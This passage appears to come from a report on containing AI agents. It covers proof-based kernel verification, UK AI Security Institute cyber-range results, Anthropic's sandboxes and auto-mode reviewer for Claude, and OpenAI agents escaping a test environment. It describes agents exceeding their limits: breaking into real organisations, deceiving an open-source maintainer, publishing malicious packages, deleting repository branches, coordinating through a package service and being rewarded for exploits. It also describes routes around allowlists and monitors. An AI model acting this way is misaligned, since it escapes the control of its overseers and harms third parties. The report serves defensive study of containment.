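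EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, in single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. The libraries may have other bugs, and a program that never crashes can still give a wrong answer. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in a widely used XML parsing library.

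A week later, the security firm Zellic published a proof about an x86 program running as a Linux process. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes the proof is the first of its kind. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's.

People can trust 180 million lines without reading them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is an unusually good way to use an AI that people don't fully trust, although the checker becomes part of the trusted code.

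People do have to read the statement that the AI proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions because proofs have become easier to produce. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes describes fuzz testing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the program ran on but the proof did not cover. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the formal model of RISC-V that their own proof relied on.

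The length of a proof may no longer be the main obstacle. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of the kernel. At the same ratio, QEMU's 1.4 million lines would need about 340 million lines of proof, less than twice what Claude wrote for the libraries. The effort would probably be much greater than that suggests, since invariants that span a large program are hard to find, and someone would first have to specify what each of QEMU's emulated devices should do. But greater capability clearly helps the defender here as well as the attacker. A proof rules out a whole class of flaws for as long as the code and the assumptions stay the same.

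### The undecidability of harm

Some researchers have argued that containing a very capable AI is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

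Suppose there were an algorithm, Harm, that could always tell whether a program will harm people. Take any program T with input I, and write a new program N that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful. Running T is harmless in itself, so N does harm exactly when T stops:

Harm(N) = true ⇔ T stops on input I.

Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy would need an algorithm, Harm, that decides whether the AI would do harm. Harm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists, and they conclude that containment is impossible.

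The proof is correct, and it means that any monitor that judges what an agent's code will do must sometimes be wrong or fail to reach an answer. But the definition of containment is very demanding, because it forbids blocking anything harmless. A monitor that blocks everything lets no harm through and needs no algorithm to detect it. Real boundaries fall somewhere in between. They block anything that isn't on a list of permitted actions, including much that is harmless.

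seL4 never has to predict what a program will do. When the program makes a request, the kernel looks for the matching capability and refuses if there is none, and it can always finish that check. Turing's result also concerns algorithms that must work for every program, whereas the seL4 researchers only had to prove facts about one, which they had designed with the proof in mind. Even the argument about Harm takes for granted that T can run without affecting the outside world, which is just what an isolation boundary is for.

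Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification but thought it useless for containing a superintelligence, because it works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. This is a good objection to trying to prove the AI itself safe, but it applies much less to verifying the kernel underneath, which handles the same few kinds of request however complicated the program making them is.

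Their argument about usefulness is stronger. An AI meant to help with epidemics or poverty needs wide access to the world, and the kernel will allow every action its permissions cover. Klein and colleagues deliberately let programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory, so they had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism works, not that anyone's policy makes sense. If an operator gives an agent a channel to a program that deletes backups, and the agent asks that program to delete them, seL4 will deliver the request exactly as specified.

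## Successive AI models tested on the same targets

Most boundaries around AI agents have no proof of correctness, so operators have to test them against more capable agents. The closest thing to an experiment is a fixed test that successive models attempt. The target is a frozen layer because nobody repairs it between attempts, so a higher score must come from the model or the resources it gets. The date when models start to succeed shows how long the target stayed hard.

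The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after release, runs two kinds of fixed test. One is a set of self-contained hacking tasks. The other is the cyber range, a simulated network that an agent must work through machine by machine.

### Tasks of rising length

In each task, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI rates the task by how long a human expert would take. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's results to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

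In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the older rate and 5.9 at the newer one, so a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes or to about an hour and a half.

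Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task would have to be before the models failed.

These estimates depend on a handful of models and very few long tasks. Still, leaving out any single model only moves the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software tests by the non-profit METR. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 tasks of its own, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

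The same formula gives a rough idea of how much time a harder target buys. Models reach a task of length T after d × log₂(T/H₀) months, so making the target ten times harder adds

d × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 × d

months, which is about 16 months at the newer rate and 27 at the older one. AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast, and a flaw in a hypervisor may take experts far longer to find than anything in the suite. But if the trend continues, a boundary that depends on being hard to search gains little time from each improvement. A boundary with no flaw to find, like a correctly proved kernel, isn't on this clock.

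### The effect of a larger budget

AISI limits each attempt at a task to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it makes the models look less capable than they are. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

In Lyptus's tests, raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lifted the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's own rate of progress, that is worth

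log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 ≈ 10 months.

The pattern on cyber ranges is similar. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two ranges. If C is the amount of computing a model may use during a run, its score S rose roughly as

S ≈ a + b × log₁₀ C,

with no sign of leveling off. Every tenfold increase in computing therefore added about the same amount, b, to the score. A boundary that survives a test has survived it at one budget, and the budgets in these tests were small. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

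### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The larger of the two ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system in 7 steps. AISI placed weaknesses in both for the agents to find. No publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before Mythos Preview did in April 2026, and a later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower too.

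AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders deliberately left no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of the first models tested on the range solved it in every completed run.

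| Range | Model | Runs that finished the range | Results published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

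Median run time also fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and median cost fell from $429 to $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

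Steady progress can produce the seemingly abrupt jump from no successes to only successes. If an attack has 32 steps and an agent completes each independently with probability q, it finishes the attack with probability q³². This is 3 percent at q = 0.90, 19 percent at 0.95, and 60 percent at 0.984, the rate Mythos Preview reached on The Last Ones. Operators who watch only for complete escapes may therefore see almost none until shortly before escapes become common. Counting the steps an agent completes gives an earlier warning.

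### What a range score leaves out

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching and responding. The simulated network was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a configuration mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they started like an attacker with a foothold inside the network. This makes Zero Energy a weaker test of breaking in from outside, but it matters less for containment because a contained agent already starts inside.

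The missing defenders are a bigger problem, since control layers often rely on somebody noticing what an agent does. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate on tests of finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85 percent for Sol to 100 percent for Astra. On tests of evading detection, it rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Monitoring may therefore stay effective for longer than barriers as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

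A range score also doesn't measure the probability of breaking a hardened boundary, because moving through a company network mostly requires exploiting different flaws from escaping a virtual machine. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. However, *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI's models did find ways out of hardened virtual machines when the company tested its isolation environments.

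A low score also doesn't mean that a boundary is safe from a model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but XBOW's researcher used it to get through both of Chrome's sandboxes. A few failed runs are also weak evidence, and Firecracker was attempted only once. An agent with a 26 percent chance of success per run would fail ten runs in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

There is some evidence that the skills carry over to real systems. AISI had models look for weaknesses in a real computing system, and one model found a five-step route that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The search cost under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought routine review would probably have missed it.

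### How long before the ability spreads

The companies that develop the strongest models control access to them and can block or monitor misuse. They lose that control with open-weight models, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The time open models take to match closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before anyone can use a new ability freely.

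In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight model for hacking on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI had found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

The gap with closed models depends on the test. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, came out in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February on AISI's short tasks, but only one from the previous November on the ranges. The gap can also be wider for writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on one set of long attack scenarios. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K3 did so later that year, as Irregular's *Assessing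 Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports.

If open-weight models continue to lag by 6 to 7 months, they will match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, around May or June 2027. Operators can install updates or reconfigure a network in that time, but they can't redesign a complicated boundary. Site Isolation, for example, took Chrome's engineers five years. Some operators don't even install updates that quickly. The sandbox product had gone 399 days without updating Firecracker, about twice the lag.

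Publishing a fix can shorten the time defenders have to act, in other software as well as Chrome. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. In November, the NCSC warned that cheap open models had already contributed to "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, those attacks have used familiar weaknesses.

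The lag does not protect a company trying to contain its own newest model. That model is inside the company's control layer before outsiders can use it, so the layer has to be ready before the model is released.

### Unsanctioned actions outside the test network

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a comparison AISI was running of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions that agents took in 10 of those runs against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

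Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are uncertain because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and some agents found and reused what an earlier agent had left online.

The agents ran in virtual machines and did not break out of them. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, according to OpenAI (2026). But nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, or not to try to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task was unsolvable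 within its limits. Agents also exceeded their limits in other runs where they had the instructions they needed, so that can't be the whole explanation.

AISI had no egress control in place, so this was not a case of one failing. It had relied on a written limit and on the models' training, and had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models. It concedes that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI still can't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. An external control layer should work whether or not they understand this, because an agent that mistakes a real target for a simulated one can do the same damage.

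Irregular had a related incident that month. It had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular's design was stricter than AISI's because it was meant to isolate the test, but nobody had checked that the isolation was in place.

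AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened the controls on internet access, added monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It was able to resume most of its testing by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Internet access was off throughout the Zero Energy runs.

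## Anthropic's containment of Claude in its products

AISI could pause its tests while it redesigned them, but a company that sells agents has to keep them running for customers and put a new model inside them every few months. In May 2026, Anthropic published an account of how it contains Claude in three products. The account includes failures that Anthropic had not foreseen.

The account covers three sources of danger: careless or malicious users, outside attackers, and the model itself. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, and Claude models had escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Training reduces the danger but does not remove it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. In one benchmark, these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single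 attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic therefore first limits what the agent can reach, then relies on training and filters to influence what it does within those limits.

### Three designs for different users

In claude.ai, the chat product, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, behind the extra kernel that gVisor provides. This design suits any user, because the user has no security decisions to make and the code never runs on their computer. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another, which are familiar problems. But the agent can't work on the user's own files, and the container's files last only for the session.

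Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the user's machine and needs access to files, commands and the network to be useful. Its typical user is a developer who can read a command and judge what it will do. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

Cowork does office work for people who may never have seen a shell command. Asking them to approve one would offer little protection, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that was always on and did not depend on the user's judgment. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, using the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows. Users chose a folder to share with the virtual machine, and their credentials stayed outside it.

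### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's approval step began to weaken within weeks. Users approved about 93 percent of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, much as people had with the elevation prompts in Windows Vista.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic later published better evidence of inattention. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans but only 3 percent of its requests for permission, so they were willing to refuse when they were reading. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts.

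Anthropic first tried to reduce how often Claude asked users for approval. It added a sandbox, built from operating system features, in which Claude could read files and write inside the project folder but had no network access by default. Commands inside the sandbox mostly ran without approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84 percent.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This can work as long as the user notices when the agent goes wrong, which gets harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had also written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. The share of users with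 such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

### The automatic reviewer

On March 24, 2026, Anthropic previewed auto mode for Claude Code, in which an AI model reviews actions and decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Claude can read files and edit the current project without review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's requests and the action Claude is about to take. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files Claude has read, where an attacker may have hidden instructions.

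The review has two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions. The second stage cut this to 0.4 percent, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic measured those misses on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude tried to help by doing more than the user had authorized. One agent, for instance, deleted branches of a shared code repository after misinterpreting an instruction. The quick check missed 6.6 percent of these actions and the full review missed 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the full review's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something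 the user said as permission.

Auto mode is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise switch off the prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for people who read every prompt carefully. Willison objected on the day of the preview that AI-based protections are inherently unpredictable. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections.

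Miss rates also depend heavily on which actions the testers choose. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with 128 scenarios, such as cleaning up branches or canceling jobs, in which auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81 percent. Some never went to the reviewer because Claude Code allows certain actions without review, but the reviewer missed 70 percent of the dangerous actions it saw. This is weak evidence, since the summary is secondhand and another AI model did most of the labeling. Still, the gap between 17 and 81 percent is a reason not to treat either number as the general miss rate.

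Anthropic kept revising the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. The reviewer's overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

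None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09 percent succeeded without auto mode.

Auto mode became generally available on July 10, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow. The user now decides only after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, although Anthropic still recommends personal review for important changes to live systems. A statistical check on some actions has thus replaced a person's decision about every action. The check does better than a tired person, and Anthropic can improve it as agents improve, but it will always miss some actions it should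 block.

### Failures before and around the sandbox

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in how Claude Code opens a project. Claude Code asks the user whether to trust the project's folder, but it used to read the project's settings before asking, so a hostile project could run its own code before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic had treated a local folder as safer than a request from the internet, although developers routinely download other people's projects. It fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. In Anderson's terms, the monitor had not been "always invoked", because Claude Code started work before the check.

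In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions, one of which sent the employee's credentials to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the request 25 times, and Claude complied 24 times. The model's defenses are meant to catch actions the user did not intend, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. An approval prompt might not have helped either, because the deceived employee would have been the one answering it. Only limits on the environment would have worked reliably, either a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach or egress control that blocked the outside address.

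After the exercise, staff shared the successful instructions on Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The security team added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

### Every function at a permitted destination

The most consequential failure in the account occurred in Cowork while its sandbox was working as designed. Cowork's network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's service because the product needs them to work. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a shared file could make Claude send other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account on that service. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

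Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of places Claude could safely contact. It now thinks of each entry as a grant of every function available there. If F(d) is the set of functions at destination d, an allowlist with n destinations gives the agent

F(d₁) ∪ F(d₂) ∪ … ∪ F(dₙ).

One function of Anthropic's service was uploading files to any customer's account. The owner of a permitted service may also add functions later, so an operator who never edits the allowlist may end up with a looser boundary than the one originally approved.

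Anthropic added a second check that lets a request to its service through only if the request carries that Cowork session's credentials. The check runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. A program with full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to interfere with the check.

Even a list of permitted functions can be too coarse. CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, describes a Claude-based assistant in Australia that canceled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class for its user. The assistant was allowed to use the booking system, which did not check who owned a reservation before canceling it. A sandbox could have prevented this only by blocking the booking system altogether. CoSAI recommends that permissions specify which functions an agent may call, whose resources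 it may act on, and up to what limit.

### Moving the agent out of the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the control loop also ran inside the virtual machine. The control loop is the program that passes the conversation to the model and carries out the actions the model requests. No part of Cowork outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it, and a successful prompt injection or a careless approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

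Under the stricter arrangement, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the control loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It considered the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confined any code that Claude ran.

That may understate the change. According to a later Anthropic guide for administrators, Claude also reads and writes files in shared folders and makes web requests directly on the user's computer. Permission checks in the Cowork application now control those actions, without the hypervisor that previously served as a backstop.

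Anthropic also moved the local connectors, which are programs that link Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated, and some had to run outside it anyway to reach a local database. Anthropic now treats them like any other program the user chooses to install. Each change was made for a sensible reason, and together they left much less of the agent inside the boundary.

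Isolation also made it harder for customers' security teams to monitor the agent. Many companies install software on employees' computers that watches for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to that software as one opaque process, so the software can't monitor what the agent does inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Losing live monitoring matters because Irregular's tests suggested that monitoring may stay effective for longer than barriers do.

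### Did only the custom parts fail?

Anthropic concluded from these cases that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself." The hypervisors, gVisor and the operating system's system-call filters had held, while the company's own allowlist filter had failed. Attackers have tested the standard parts for years, but few people outside the company had examined the parts Anthropic built.

Several other incidents fit this conclusion. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that a researcher found two ways around Claude Code's network filter, which Anthropic also wrote. One had existed since the filter's general release on October 20, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on March 27, 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the flaw before the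 researcher's report arrived.

In July, the security company Armadin described weaknesses in Cowork's Windows service and allowlist. Anthropic did not count them as a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the computer (SC Media, *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox*, 2026). In November, *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect* (rulestack, 2026) described a flaw in Claude Code on Macs. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, but its file-editing tools run outside it, and code inside the sandbox could influence where an edit went.

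The case hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's conclusion became public on July 23. Researchers at Accomplish AI gave Cowork access to one folder on a Mac and sent it one short message. The agent then read and changed files across the computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that Cowork had made the Mac's whole file system available to the virtual machine and relied on the virtual machine's Linux kernel to let only the administrator account use it. A flaw in that kernel removed the restriction. Anthropic had said in May that the virtual machine could access only the chosen folder and Claude's own settings.

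Nobody broke the hypervisor, so in a narrow sense the standard isolation software held again. But the flaw was in the Linux kernel, which is also standard and as widely tested as any software in use. Anthropic contributed to the failure by relying on the kernel for a job that the hypervisor could have done by sharing less. A sound component gives little protection if the designer leaves a wide opening in it, and knowing whether the component is standard or custom doesn't reveal whether such an opening exists.

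Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed. According to Techzine's *Claude Cowork escapes from virtual machine*, Linux's developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, but Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and released no specific fix. Newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. Anthropic seems to have made that change mainly for convenience, since two weeks earlier TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* had described it as a way to keep tasks running while the user's computer is off.

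Cowork's boundary has moved again, to Anthropic's servers, where claude.ai's boundary was from the start. Some users of the newest version can no longer run tasks locally. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions can still reach the user's files, browser and other programs while the desktop app is open, so part of the old problem remains. People who still run Cowork locally have to tighten its settings themselves.

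A good record also may not last. Attackers tend to start with the easiest part, so they have little need to attack a hypervisor while new code offers an easy way in. The record also comes mostly from attacks by humans and weaker models. Three months after Anthropic's account, Trail of Bits' agent escaped from an up-to-date QEMU virtual machine. Cowork uses other hypervisors, but their reputation rests on the same kind of evidence.

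### Test environments with an open connection

Anthropic's models have also got past their restrictions in its tests. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user asked the model to escape from its container and send a message. The model reached the wider internet from a system that was supposed to contact only a few services. CoSAI recounts that the researcher in charge learned of its success from an unexpected email. The model then published details of its method without being asked. Anthropic noted that the computer was separate from the one holding the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and that this was not a full escape from containment.

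The more serious incidents did not require an escape. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched the records from 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The tests involved an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other's arrangements, and an internet connection they both thought was closed was open. The same kind of mistake had affected Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models.

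The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company had noticed any of them until the search. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test records, which is a poor way to find rare events. If reviewers examine a random 1 percent of all runs, the chance that they see at least one of the six is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6 percent.

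Even a 10 percent sample would have had slightly less than an even chance.

The prompt had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and the three models involved reacted differently to signs that this was false. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real, convinced itself that it wasn't, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model broke into its target, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. Mythos 5 also accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests that month.

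Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. In April, Anthropic had begun a security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and blocked outgoing connections from its computing clusters by default, but the company overlooked tests run by outside partners.

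Anthropic paused its cyber tests, and some of its training, while it added more layers. A monitor now looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each test, partners must check that the environment is sealed, and they should first let the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts must now state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement of fact may turn out to be false, as it did in July.

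The same review offers the best support for Anthropic's conclusion about standard software. In recent internal tests that used the company's sandbox tools, the review found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, none of which led to damage outside. Even so, Anthropic evidently no longer considers a good record sufficient, since it moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and used unreleased models to look for flaws in its virtualization software.

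Fewer escapes in future tests would not necessarily show that the containment had worked. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model released in November is better at finding flaws than its predecessor but less inclined to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. An operator who counted escapes would see an improvement even if the sandbox had not changed. Testing the sandbox itself requires instructing the model to escape.

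## OpenAI's research environment in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models were working on hacking exercises when they got out of their test environment without being told to. Within a week, they had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI repaired the control layer around its research agents once and redesigned it twice in under three months.

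### A package service connected to both sides

OpenAI trained and tested its models in containers, one for each run. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it wanted to give each agent a usable computer, with a command line, a browser and the ability to install software, and to control network access separately. Some tasks allowed no internet access, and others let agents read web pages through a cache that OpenAI controlled.

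Many agents also needed software packages, which normally come from public sites. To keep containers from contacting those sites directly, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. Agents got packages from Artifactory, which fetched them from the internet. This reduced outside access and made installation more reliable.

The package service was connected to both the sandbox and the internet. An agent without internet access stayed offline only if the service did nothing except deliver packages, so the service was part of the trusted code. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and judged that it struck the right balance between security and usefulness for known threats, such as traffic to prohibited destinations. It had also given many tasks the same credential for the service, which made it harder to keep their agents apart.

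Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, where permitting a destination also permitted everything the destination could do. OpenAI's agents went further and found flaws in the permitted destination.

### May and June: misuse during training

On May 8, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept working for a long time, and tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, another agent was missing a file and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the package service as a message board.

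By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the message board. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next serious incident, in July, did not know about the board.

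The leak was more harmful because these were training runs. A leak during training can make models better at finding leaks, as well as letting them out. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did to earn the reward. Some agents completed tasks by exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and the training rewarded them for it. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs behind the model that did most of the damage in July.

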